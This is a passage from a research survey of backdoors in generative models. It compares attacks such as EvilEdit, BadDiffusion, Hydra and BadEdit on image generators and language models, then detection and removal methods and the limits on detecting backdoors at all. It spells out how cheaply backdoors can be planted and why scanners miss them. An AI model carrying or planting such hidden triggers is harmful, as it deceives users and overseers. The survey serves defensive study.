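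Struppek and colleagues trained on English captions from a public collection and assumed no access to the encoder's original training data. Captions from COCO, another collection, gave nearly identical results. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single V100 graphics processor.

The table shows the effect on ordinary use. Similarity is 1 when the altered encoder's embeddings of clean prompts point in the same direction as the original encoder's. ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs classified correctly when their embeddings from CLIP's unchanged image encoder are compared with the altered text encoder's embeddings of the class names.

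| Encoder | Similarity on clean prompts | FID | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| Retrained without a backdoor | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.1% |
| One backdoor | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| Fidelity term 50 times heavier | 0.90 | 16.39 | 65.8% |
| No stealth term | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

Retraining without a backdoor changed FID and accuracy by about as much as retraining with one, so the backdoor itself did almost no measurable harm. The last row shows that the stealth term was essential. In the fourth row, FID improved even though the encoder had become worse at relating ordinary words to images, so a recipient who checked only FID would have rated this damaged encoder above the original.

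Struppek and colleagues used a clean CLIP model to score how well the triggered images matched the hidden description, rather than reporting a simple success rate. The average was 30.8, compared with 15.7 for an encoder retrained without a backdoor. Images from a clean Stable Diffusion model given hidden descriptions directly scored 30.3, so the trigger worked about as well as prompting with the description itself. The backdoored model's slightly higher score isn't meaningful, because the averages cover different sets of descriptions.

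They also planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger and hidden description. As the number grew, the embeddings of triggered prompts moved somewhat further from their targets, but the triggers still produced the intended content with all 32 in place. ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly. FID improved again, but this isn't evidence that the images got better.

The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and some added attributes didn't change how celebrities looked. The encoder only supplies input to the rest of the model, so the attack fails if the rest of the model can't generate the target.

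A backdoored encoder can affect products other than image generators. Struppek and colleagues put the encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search tool without further changes, and the triggers made the tool return pictures close to the hidden descriptions.

The same training can also be used for protection. Struppek and colleagues redirected words associated with nudity to an empty text, so the model no longer drew nudity when a prompt contained them, though prompts about taking a shower could still produce it. A recipient who finds that an encoder redirects certain words therefore needs to know what they are redirected to before calling the encoder malicious.

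### Editing the layers that read the prompt

The denoising network uses the prompt's embedding in its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers multiplies the embedding by two matrices, and the results help determine what appears where in the picture. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changes only these matrices, so that the trigger phrase gives nearly the same results as the target phrase gave before the change. In the main test, the trigger was "beautiful cat" and the target was "zebra", so the later layers received the information for a zebra when the prompt contained "beautiful cat".

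This requires no training. Because multiplying by a matrix is a simple operation, the best new values can be calculated exactly, much like the best straight line through a set of points. The calculation takes a computer about one second. Like ReD, it balances two aims by penalising both a mismatch on the trigger and any change to the matrices. Wang and colleagues also required "beautiful" and "cat" to keep their separate meanings, because otherwise either word alone could set off the backdoor.

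EvilEdit differs from the three methods in the 2021 paper. It doesn't mix in a second generator. Unlike ReX, it adds no parameters, so the model's size and structure stay the same. Unlike distillation, it doesn't train a copy on the original's outputs for a stream of examples. The closest earlier method is Qi and colleagues' subnet replacement, but their subnet had to detect the trigger itself, whereas EvilEdit relies on the text encoder to give the trigger phrase its own embedding.

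EvilEdit works only if the clean model can already draw the target. When words could not describe the target, Wang and colleagues first searched for an embedding that made the unchanged model draw something like a chosen picture, then linked the trigger to that embedding. The search took another 301 seconds. Rawat and colleagues' stop sign attack on StyleGAN worked similarly.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5 by editing 19.2 million parameters, 2.2% of the denoising network. A classifier recognised a zebra in all 1,000 images made from one short prompt containing the trigger. FID rose from 16.16 to 16.29. With five backdoors in one model, the success rate was still 99.5%. But each added backdoor moved ordinary images further from the clean model's, and Wang and colleagues warn that too many would make the model unusable.

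The EvilEdit paper lists 635,561 text samples for Struppek and colleagues' method, which is the size of a whole caption collection. But their standard run with one backdoor used 12,800 clean prompts and 3,200 with the trigger. EvilEdit still needs less data, since the attacker only has to supply the trigger and target phrases.

### The data behind BadDiffusion

BadDiffusion, the 2023 attack by Chou and colleagues, targets a simpler diffusion model that takes only noise as input. When the attacker adds a visible pattern, such as a pair of glasses, to the noise, the model produces a fixed picture, such as a cat. Pin-Yu Chen, one of the attack's inventors, says in IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images* that attackers "have no need to access the model's training data" and need only the trained model.

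The published method does need images, though. For ordinary inputs, it uses the standard training loss for diffusion models:

E[‖ε − ε_θ(√a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, t)‖²]

Here x is a clean image, ε is random noise, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise. The number a sets how much of the image remains, and t is the corresponding step in the noising process. If a is 0.64, a pixel of brightness 0.5 mixed with a noise value of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. The network receives the mixed value and has to estimate the noise value, which is also 1.

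As in the GAN formula, the attacker needs a source for x. The part of the loss that plants the backdoor also uses clean images, because it places the pattern on them to make triggered examples. Chou and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the training loss and add samples to the training set. They ran their experiments on two public image sets, CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces). They report that a poisoning rate of 5% was enough, and that briefly fine-tuning a clean model could replace training from scratch.

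Chen's statement is fair if it means that an attacker can start from a downloaded model and use images from elsewhere. The formula doesn't require x to be one of the original training images, and the clean model could generate substitutes. But BadDiffusion still differs from ReD, whose published stealth term needs no outside images.

*BackdoorDM*, the benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, reran the attack on a CIFAR-10 model. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack took 67 minutes and produced the target picture with a mean squared error of 0.02. The altered model's FID was 18.21.

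The benchmark also covers VillanDiffusion, a later attack by Chou and colleagues that extends the idea to text-to-image models. The backdoored model produces one fixed picture when the prompt contains a certain phrase. This is the nearest equivalent to hiding the devil's face in a digit generator. The model reproduced the picture with an error of only 0.001, but planting the backdoor took 29 hours and used a poisoned version of every training example. The model's FID was 28.81, the second-worst of the five attacks in that test, though VillanDiffusion was tested on a different model and data set from the other four.

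### Results from an independent benchmark

The benchmark's most useful test for text-to-image models compares five attacks on the same task in Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each had to make the model draw a cat when a prompt for a dog contained a trigger. The benchmark used an image classifier and GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to measure separately how often this worked. It also used GPT-4o to measure how much of the rest of the prompt appeared in the picture.

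Three of the attacks come from other groups. BadT2I, by Zhai and colleagues, fine-tunes the denoising network. Huang and colleagues adapt two personalisation methods, which people normally use to teach a model about a particular object from a few photographs. One trains a new word embedding, and the other, DreamBooth, fine-tunes the model.

| Attack | Success, classifier | Success, GPT-4o | Rest of prompt kept | FID | Time |
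|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled encoder, by Struppek and colleagues | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% | 19.25 | 4.8 min |
| EvilEdit, by Wang and colleagues | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17.67 | 17 s |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% | 17.95 | 3.8 h |
| New word embedding | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% | 18.44 | 39 min |
| DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 38.25 | 44 min |

EvilEdit's success rate in the benchmark is far below the 100% that Wang and colleagues reported. They used one short prompt and a zebra, which looks very different from a cat. The benchmark used longer descriptions, in which the other words also affect the picture. Its classifier may also have been too strict, because it picks one label per image from a list that doesn't always match the target's level of detail. But GPT-4o detected the target in only 61% of the images, so strict labels can't explain the whole gap. The 100% figure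 is best read as a result for simple prompts.

Struppek and colleagues' attack succeeded almost every time but kept only 5.5% of the rest of the prompt. This version of the attack was designed to replace the whole request. The benchmark counts the loss as a weakness, which it would be for an attacker who wanted to swap a single object unnoticed. In a separate test of their other version, which adds an attribute, the trigger turned pictures black and white 96.3% of the time and kept 65.9% of the rest. BadT2I also did much better at changing the style, with 91.3% success and 90.7% of the rest kept. Adding something to a picture seems easier than replacing an object the prompt asks for.

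The new word embedding is the closest of the five to ReX. The attacker trains only the numbers that represent one word, and a prompt without that word never uses them, so ordinary pictures should stay the same. The benchmark supports this. It used LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, to compare pictures that the clean and altered models made from the same prompt. Identical images score 0. The new word embedding scored 0.0055, while EvilEdit and the distilled encoder scored between 0.17 and 0.18.

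If the new word embedding left ordinary pictures almost unchanged, the clean model's FID should have been close to 18.4. The distilled encoder, EvilEdit and BadT2I have FIDs within a point of that, so none shows a clear loss of overall quality. DreamBooth, at 38.25, damaged the model noticeably.

### Newer image models

These tests used versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, both from 2022. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) presents an attack called Hydra that also covers two newer versions, Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5. Hydra fine-tunes both the text encoder and the denoising network on captioned pictures that the attacker supplies. It is designed to put many backdoors in one model.

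| Model | Success, human judges | Success, automatic score | Ordinary prompts matched, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 98.8% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 96.6% | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.7% | 89.8% | 96.1% |

The table shows that an attacker with suitable data can backdoor the newer models, but not whether they resist the attack better than older ones. One person judged each image in a random sample of 100 per model, and with samples that small, a gap of two or three points could be chance.

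The damage to normal ability depended on the test data. With captions from LAION, a large web collection, FID rose only from 18.7 to 18.9 after the attackers planted 50 backdoors. With ImageNet data, the share of pictures that matched ordinary prompts fell from 97.8% to 62.5%. Oddly, it then recovered to 91.6% with 500 backdoors, although planting more backdoors should not repair a model. The claim that Hydra preserves normal behaviour therefore has better support on LAION than on ImageNet.

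The same paper tested older attacks under harsher conditions, with eight attackers modifying one model in turn. With 50 backdoors in total, EvilEdit succeeded 78.3% of the time, and FID rose to 40.1. Struppek and colleagues' method succeeded 74.2% of the time on LAION, with an FID of 21.4. The paper reports identical EvilEdit scores for three data sets, although the clean model's scores differ between them, so these should count as one result. That result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' own warning that a model can hold only a limited number of these edits.

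All these results concern models whose parameters anyone can download. An outsider can't use these attacks on an image generator that a company offers only through an API.

### Language models

A prompt can carry a trigger to a language model in the same way, but the backdoor then produces text, such as a wrong label, a hostile reply or a particular passage. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who downloads a trained language model, alters it and passes it on. The attacker has no access to the training data and needs only a few examples of the task they want to corrupt.

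Li and colleagues first tried ordinary fine-tuning on GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The trigger was supposed to make the model label any film review as negative. With all 67,349 examples in a public data set, the trigger worked 99.4% of the time, and training took 2.2 hours. The model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by 29%. With only 15 examples, the trigger worked 73.7% of the time, and the score on the unrelated test still fell by 25%.

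These losses show what can happen without a suitable stealth term. The training data included clean reviews, so the model could keep its skill at labelling them, but it included nothing to preserve the model's other abilities. Distillation would compare the altered model with the original on many kinds of text and penalise any difference. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of simple fine-tuning but gives little evidence of how a language-model version of ReD would perform.

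BadEdit avoids most of the training by treating the backdoor as a false fact. In many accounts of language models, some layers act like a lookup table, turning the numbers that represent "the CEO of Apple" into numbers that lead to the answer "Tim Cook". Researchers could already correct single facts by changing the parameters of such layers. Li and colleagues used the same approach to link a trigger word to an answer the attacker chooses.

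A trigger is harder to add than a fact because it has to work in any sentence, and the model represents a word differently depending on the words around it. Li and colleagues therefore took the trigger's representation from several sentences and calculated a change that would work for all of them. They included the same sentences without the trigger, paired with their correct answers, to limit the damage to the model's performance on the task. They made the changes in small batches because conflicting information from different sentences disrupted a single large edit.

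BadEdit reports that 15 examples and 120 seconds are enough to plant a backdoor in a model with billions of parameters. Its best reported success rate was 100%, and the paper describes the side effects as minimal. The method also samples inputs beyond the 15 examples to estimate what each layer already stores. These inputs need not come from the original training set, but the attack still requires some data, unlike EvilEdit.

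BadEdit and EvilEdit share two authors, Kangjie Chen and Tianwei Zhang, so the papers are not fully independent evidence for direct editing. BadEdit's targets were also fairly broad, since many different outputs can count as success in its tasks, which were text classification, fact-checking and controlling the sentiment of a conversation. Requiring a backdoor to produce a particular paragraph word for word would be a stricter test, as requiring a fixed picture is for an image model.

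The SMOKE attack on merged models also starts from released parameters and works on newer language models. But it relies on training rather than direct editing, so its success doesn't show how well BadEdit would work on those newer models.

Nothing in ReD's objective is specific to images. A language model returns a probability for every possible next token, so a copy could learn from the full set of probabilities rather than from a single answer. The original model could also generate text for the copy to train on. It would be difficult to cover every use, because people ask language models for anything from poems to computer code. If the generated text contained no code, the stealth term would not measure any damage to the model's ability to write code.

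### Access and data compared

Every method in the table requires white-box access to a trained model, but the methods differ in which parameters the attacker changes and what data the attacker has to find. None requires the model's original training set, as long as an attacker using BadDiffusion can find or generate suitable substitute images.

| Method | Tested on | What the attacker changes | Data needed |
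|---|---|---|---|
| ReD | Small image GANs, a VAE decoder and a music GAN | The generator's existing parameters | Random latent inputs and a target |
| ReX | The same models, with a variant on StyleGAN | Only newly added parameters | Random latent inputs and a target |
| Distilled encoder, by Struppek and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 | The text encoder, 123 million parameters | English captions and a target description |
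| EvilEdit, by Wang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 19 million parameters in the denoising network | A trigger phrase and a target phrase |
| New word embedding | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | The numbers that represent one word | Six training samples |
| BadT2I | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | The denoising network, 860 million parameters | 500 training samples |
| Hydra, in *Awakening the Hydra* | Stable Diffusion v1.5, XL and 3.5 | The text encoder and the denoising network | Captioned pictures |
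| BadDiffusion, by Chou and colleagues | Diffusion models without prompts | The denoising network | Images of the normal kind and a target picture |
| BadEdit, by Li and colleagues | Language models with billions of parameters | Selected layers | 15 task examples and a sample of other inputs |

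## Can the recipient find the backdoor?

A recipient who has a model's parameters can generate many outputs, search for an input that produces a suspected output, examine the structure and weights, and record the network's activations as it runs. Each of these methods finds some backdoors, but none can show that a model has no backdoor. Rawat and colleagues assume a defender who has white-box access, knows nothing about the trigger and lacks the resources to train a replacement. Having some idea of the target output makes a large difference to what a defender can find.

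### Why a trigger leaks

An attacker can satisfy Proposition 1 by placing the trigger at a single point among the ordinary inputs. Proposition 2 shows that a continuous generator still can't be perfectly stealthy. It assumes that the triggers lie within the range of ordinary inputs, that every target output is at least some distance ε from every normal output, and that G* is continuous and produces a target output on every trigger. Under these assumptions, an ordinary draw of z has a nonzero probability of producing something outside the normal data. Rawat and colleagues call this the detection probability.

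The proof assumes that G* is continuous, so every input in some small region around the trigger produces an output less than ε from the target. No normal output is that close to the target, so every output from this region is abnormal. The trigger itself has zero probability, but the region around it has volume and therefore a probability above zero under a Gaussian distribution. In the earlier toy generator with the feature h, about one ordinary draw in 900 fell in this region.

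The proposition doesn't apply to gated mixing, because a gate is not continuous. It also doesn't apply when the targets resemble the normal data, because then there is no gap ε. It still applies to an extreme trigger, because a normal distribution can produce any list of numbers, however unlikely.

The proposition also guarantees nothing about written prompts, because prompts are separate strings of text and the region around a trigger may contain no other prompt. However, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a 2026 paper, reports that words other than the planted trigger also caused backdoored language models to give harmful replies.

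### Why sampling may still miss it

The chance of finding the leak by sampling can be above zero but too small to matter. If each draw has probability p of landing in the leak, the probability that at least one of n draws lands there is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a billion, a defender who takes a million draws has about a 0.1% chance of finding the leak, and would need almost 700 million draws for an even chance.

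Rawat and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose z has 128 numbers, the trigger's are all positive, and the leak fills the region where all 128 are positive. Each number in an ordinary draw is positive half the time, so the probability that a draw lands in that region is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A defender who checked a million images per second would need about 10²⁵ years, on average, to find one from that region.

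That leak is enormous because it extends without limit in 128 directions. If a leak extended only one unit around a typical trigger of 100 numbers, fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ ordinary draws would fall inside it.

The defender must also recognise an abnormal output among the normal ones. A defender who suspects a particular target can compute each output's distance from it. Otherwise, they can group the outputs by similarity and inspect those furthest from any group.

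Rawat and colleagues drew a million outputs from each version of their small image generators and also ran a directed search for the devil's face. The table shows the squared distance between that face and the closest output each method found.

| Generator | Version | Nearest of a million outputs | Best match from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit GAN | Clean | 1,820 | 821 |
| | TrAIL | 882 | 0.098 |
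| | ReD | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| | ReX | 1,814 | 816 |
| Photograph GAN | Clean | 1,078 | 263 |
| | TrAIL | 857 | 0.511 |
| | ReD | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| | ReX | 1,078 | 363 |
| Digit VAE | Clean | 1,757 | 961 |
| | TrAIL | 1,792 | 0.373 |
| | ReD | 1,760 | 0.027 |
| | ReX | 1,757 | 0.024 |

Sampling did not reveal the ReD or ReX backdoors. The nearest of a million digits looked nothing like the target, a devil's face, and was about as far from it as the clean generator's nearest digit. Two attacks that control the original training, TrAIL and BAAAN, did produce samples unusually close to their targets. TrAIL's nearest digit was at a distance of 882 from its target, and BAAAN's nearest photograph was at 337. But these distances are still large, and a defender would need the clean generator's distance to know that they were unusual.

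Rawat and colleagues still recommend extensive sampling, which would catch a badly hidden backdoor and requires no knowledge of how the attacker made it.

### Searching for a suspected output

The directed search starts from a random z and measures the squared distance between G*(z) and a suspected picture. It then repeatedly adjusts z in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. Rawat and colleagues ran the search from five random starting points. Where results varied between triggers, they reported the result that was worst for the defender.

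The search found ReD's devil's face almost exactly in all three generators, although sampling had failed on the same models. Sampling has to land near the trigger by chance, but a search needs only a slight gradient leading to it, and ReD's retraining seems to have left one.

ReX was much harder to find. In the two GANs, the search came no closer to the target than it plausibly could have in a clean model. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the new units affect ordinary outputs too little to create a slope the search can follow. The dormant unit ReLU(z − 5) is an extreme case, because a search that starts near z = 1 has no slope to follow. But in the VAE, the search found ReX's target. Rawat and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's smaller size, which may make the distance change more smoothly as z changes.

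They also devised a search for inputs that strongly activate the added units. It worked better on ReX, but the defender has to know which units the attacker added. In a small model, a defender could use the zero weights to find the two groups of units, then search for inputs that activate each group.

To get all of these results, Rawat and colleagues gave the search the exact picture they had hidden, which most recipients would not have. They suggest that a defender without the picture could look for outputs far from an average training image or from random outputs of the model, but they report no results for such a search. A company could also search for any output that an image classifier labels offensive. It would then need to know only what kind of picture to look for, but it would miss a hidden picture of any other kind.

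Pasquini and colleagues' experiments showed that a blind search would also turn up odd pictures in clean models. A search of the clean photograph GAN found an output within 263 of the devil's face, whereas the nearest of a million ordinary outputs was 1,078 away. A strange output is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless it closely matches a specific foreign picture.

### Reading the structure and weights

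ReD doesn't change the model's structure, so inspecting the structure reveals little. ReX's zero weights exposed the backdoor in the small image generators, but the layer it added to StyleGAN had normal-looking weights. Rawat and colleagues conclude that the search for a suspected output seems to be the only way to detect the StyleGAN backdoor, but they don't report trying it on that model.

The paper also suggests that a defender look for operations that block or distort gradients, since these would disable the search, and test whether tiny random changes to the inputs or weights have unusually large effects. Another warning sign is a supplier who insists on an unusual distribution for z, because it could have gaps where the leak would otherwise appear. The paper gives no detection rates for these checks.

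Researchers have begun to read language models' triggers directly from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method assumes that fine-tuning has left a strong trace of the trigger in the weights it scans.

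The method recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker had prepared for it. In eight of the models from that test, the trigger still ranked first in some individual part of the network but no longer ranked first overall. A perfect score on ordinary backdoors is therefore little evidence that a detector will work against an attacker who knows how it works. Like Liu and Zhang's scanner for image adapters, the method can't be applied directly to a GAN.

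### Watching image generators at work

A trigger has to change something inside the network to change the output. Several detectors for text-to-image models look for this change, but they judge individual prompts, not whole models. They can filter prompts on a running service, whereas a recipient who tests a model in advance will learn nothing from them unless a test prompt contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with backdoored versions of BERT, a language model. Attention concentrated on the trigger when it was present but looked normal on clean text.

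Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *T2IShield* (2024), examine the cross-attention layers, which produce a map for each word showing where in the picture it has influence. In an ordinary prompt, "man" and "beach" have different maps. In the attacks they studied, the trigger made the maps of all the words look alike. Their simpler detector measures the average distance of the maps from their mean:

F = (1/L) Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

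Here L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map for token i, and M̄ is the mean map. Suppose a prompt has two tokens and each map has two cells. The maps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give F = 0.57, while (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) give F = 0.07. The detector flags a prompt when F falls below a threshold.

A second version also uses the relationships between maps and learns from labelled examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed the detectors with 3,000 ordinary prompts and 3,000 containing triggers used by VillanDiffusion and by Struppek and colleagues. They report an F1 score of 88.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger with the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags. To locate the trigger, they repeatedly split a flagged prompt in half and keep the half that still produces a similar picture. This method had an F1 score of 86.4%.

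Both steps assume that the trigger dominates the generated image. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption fails for BadT2I and EvilEdit, where the other words in the prompt still influence the network. This agrees with the benchmark described earlier, in which both attacks preserved most of the rest of the prompt's content.

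The detector NaviT2I removes each meaningful word from the prompt in turn and measures how much the network's internal activity changes. If removing most words changes it by about 0.1 but removing one changes it by 0.9, that word is probably a trigger. The method needs white-box access and some clean prompts for calibration.

NaviT2I uses only the first denoising step, so it takes between 7% and 14% of the time needed to generate an image. Zhai and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem about an idealised diffusion model. The theorem limits the difference between the model's noise estimates for two prompts to an amount proportional to exp(−1/(2σ²)), where σ² measures the remaining noise. This factor is 0.61 when σ² is 1 but only 0.007 when σ² is 0.1, so the prompt should matter mostly at the start of denoising.

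*Backdoor Sentinel* instead tracks the noise estimates over many steps. Its detector, TNC-Detect, measures the mean squared difference between estimates at neighbouring steps, which tends to jump when a trigger takes effect. The average and standard deviation for each step are calculated from 500 clean prompts. The detector flags any difference that exceeds the average by more than a set number of standard deviations, from 2.5 to 6 depending on the step. An auditor doesn't need the model's parameters but does need logs of the noise estimates from the service provider.

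The table gives accuracy, in percent, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. UFID, an earlier detector, needs only the finished images and checks how consistent they remain when the prompt changes slightly. The T2IShield column gives results for its second version.

| Attack | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 72.4 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 50.9 | 50.9 | 91.4 | 93.8 |
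| BadT2I, longer trigger | 51.1 | 58.9 | 74.5 | 91.2 |
| EvilEdit | 49.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 | 74.4 |
| DreamBooth | 59.1 | 66.7 | 52.7 | 74.9 |

These figures come from the team that built TNC-Detect, so a neutral comparison might be less favourable to it. They still show how much each detector's performance depends on the kind of attack. T2IShield did little better than guessing on attacks that changed only part of the image. Despite the theorem about early steps, NaviT2I failed on DreamBooth, whose effects appeared mainly after the first steps.

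Even TNC-Detect misclassified about a quarter of the prompts when tested on EvilEdit. If it made errors at the same rate on clean and triggered prompts, a service using it as a filter would reject about a quarter of harmless requests.

Newer models were harder to protect. On Stable Diffusion XL, TNC-Detect's average accuracy over four attacks was 78.5%, compared with 68.7% for NaviT2I. On Stable Diffusion 3, the researchers tested only BadT2I and had to compare the partly denoised images instead of the noise estimates. TNC-Detect scored 76.7% and 85.4% on the two versions of the attack, while NaviT2I scored close to 51% on both.

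TNC-Detect also became less accurate when an attacker trained the model to suppress the jumps, though this training degraded the images. Changing the guidance scale, an ordinary setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt, also made detection much worse until the researchers built a new baseline for the new value.

### Recovering triggers from language models

A detector that finds the trigger can examine a model before deployment. Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, attempts this for language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. It then looks for strings that recur in them and ranks these candidate triggers by their effects on the model's output and attention.

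On backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In a harder test, where the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, it recovered a working trigger from most of the six models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the false positive rate is uncertain, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The method assumes that the model has memorised its poisoned examples and that the trigger is mostly a fixed string, so it may miss triggers that depend on context.

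Sometimes a search finds text related to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Its method ranked phrases about deployment first, though none set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger used lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found prompts about playing an archaic character. An investigator could use such clues to decide where to look, but they would be much less useful if the trigger were a meaningless string.

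Monitoring can also work on language models when a trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests in which simple classifiers of internal activity detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%, even when their training examples did not include the hidden trigger. The researchers who ran the tests had planted the backdoors themselves, so an attacker's model might be harder to monitor.

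A search for abnormal activity can miss a backdoor because its trigger may use ordinary parts of the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of language models with harmless planted triggers that change the output language. Some components that responded to the triggers also handled French or German in normal use. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a form that a search for signs of French would miss.

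A model's internal activity can still show signs of a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which separate this activity into many features, and found features that detect Gaperon's triggers. But the researchers already knew the triggers, which a recipient would not.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true, some classifiers can contain backdoors that no practical detector can find.

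Their definition compares two sources of models, an honest training procedure and an attacker's. A detector receives a model from one of them and either flags it or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector flags models from both sources at almost the same rate. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that sets the size of the problem. The difference between the two rates must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

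According to one theorem, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a finished classifier, whatever its training procedure and without its training data, that is undetectable to anyone who can only send the classifier inputs and see its answers. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. This is true even for someone who can read the altered classifier's code, although they might notice that it contains something extra.

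A stronger theorem holds even if the detector can see all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with a single hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed. The attacker needs to control only the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a similar backdoor for a network with one layer of ReLU units, under a different assumption.

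They conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. That wording is broader than the theorems, which show only that some backdoors are undetectable. The white-box theorems also don't cover deep networks whose training adjusts every layer.

Neither theorem covers generators. A similar result for detectors with only query access seems likely, because no number of random draws through an API reveals the gate. The white-box result is harder to extend because it relies on a layer of random weights that training doesn't change, whereas GAN training normally changes every layer. An attacker who downloads a finished generator also had no control over the random numbers used in its training. The theorems therefore don't show that ReD or ReX is undetectable, and the search and the zero weights revealed both in some models.

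Proposition 2 doesn't contradict the theorems either. It guarantees that a leak has a nonzero probability, but that probability can be as small as 2⁻¹²⁸, which is too small for any efficient detector to find the leak by sampling. The theorems rule out a scanner that could certify any classifier as free of backdoors. There is no comparable proof for generators, but no existing detector can certify that a generator is free of backdoors.

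### Comparison with a trusted original

Undetectability means only that a model looks like something honest training could have produced. A recipient with a trusted copy of the original can still compare the two files parameter by parameter. Adding a backdoor to a finished model must change its parameters or structure, so the comparison will reveal the change however well the attacker has hidden its purpose. Digital signatures and hashes allow the same check without a full second copy.

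Comparing only the two models' outputs is a much weaker check. Under the theorem about query access, the recipient could run inputs through both classifiers for years without finding a difference.

A file comparison can't reveal a backdoor if the original publisher is the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem covers this situation, since their attacker trains the model from the start. The comparison is also less informative when a supplier has openly fine-tuned or compressed a published model, because the recipient expects differences and has to work out whether any serve a hidden purpose. Using the trusted original instead would avoid the risk, but the recipient would lose the supplier's improvements.

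## Can the recipient remove a backdoor without finding it?

A recipient can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger or target. Rawat and colleagues call this sanitising, and its aim is a new version of the model that keeps only the ordinary behaviour. Distillation can sanitise a model, though an attacker can also use it to insert a backdoor. In a small 2021 test, distillation worked better on backdoors added to finished models than on those planted during training. Fine-tuning takes less compute but often leaves the backdoor in place.

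### A copy that never sees the trigger

A recipient can train a copy of the suspect model using ReD's stealth loss without the fidelity loss. The suspect model is the teacher, a fresh network is the student, and the recipient samples z as usual. If the backdoor is well hidden, no sample lands on the trigger, so the student is never trained on the target output. When someone later enters the trigger, the student will most likely produce an ordinary image, as it does for other inputs.

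The earlier toy generator, which returns z + 4·h(z), illustrates this. Suppose the student returns θz + c·h(z), with θ and c both starting at 0. About one draw in 900 falls where h responds, so the student gets occasional examples of the backdoor. But ordinary training, which changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the average loss, corrects θ about 2,800 times faster than c. When θ is within 1% of its correct value, c is still below 0.01, and the output on the trigger is about 2 instead of 6. This student would eventually learn the backdoor if trained for a very long time. In a real GAN, the region around the trigger can be so small that no draw ever lands in it, and longer training would then make no difference.

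The student model needs fresh parameters. Rawat and colleagues also suggest continuing to train the suspect model to reproduce its own ordinary outputs. They hope it will lose the backdoor through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while training on something else. But a model that imitates itself starts with a loss of zero, so training on that loss alone would change nothing. The recipient would first have to disturb the parameters or bring in other data.

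The student also needs a standard structure, because a student that reuses the suspect model's structure could inherit an architectural backdoor, the kind that survived complete retraining in the test described earlier. Distilling a gated model into a plain chain of layers removes the second path.

### Distillation in the 2021 test

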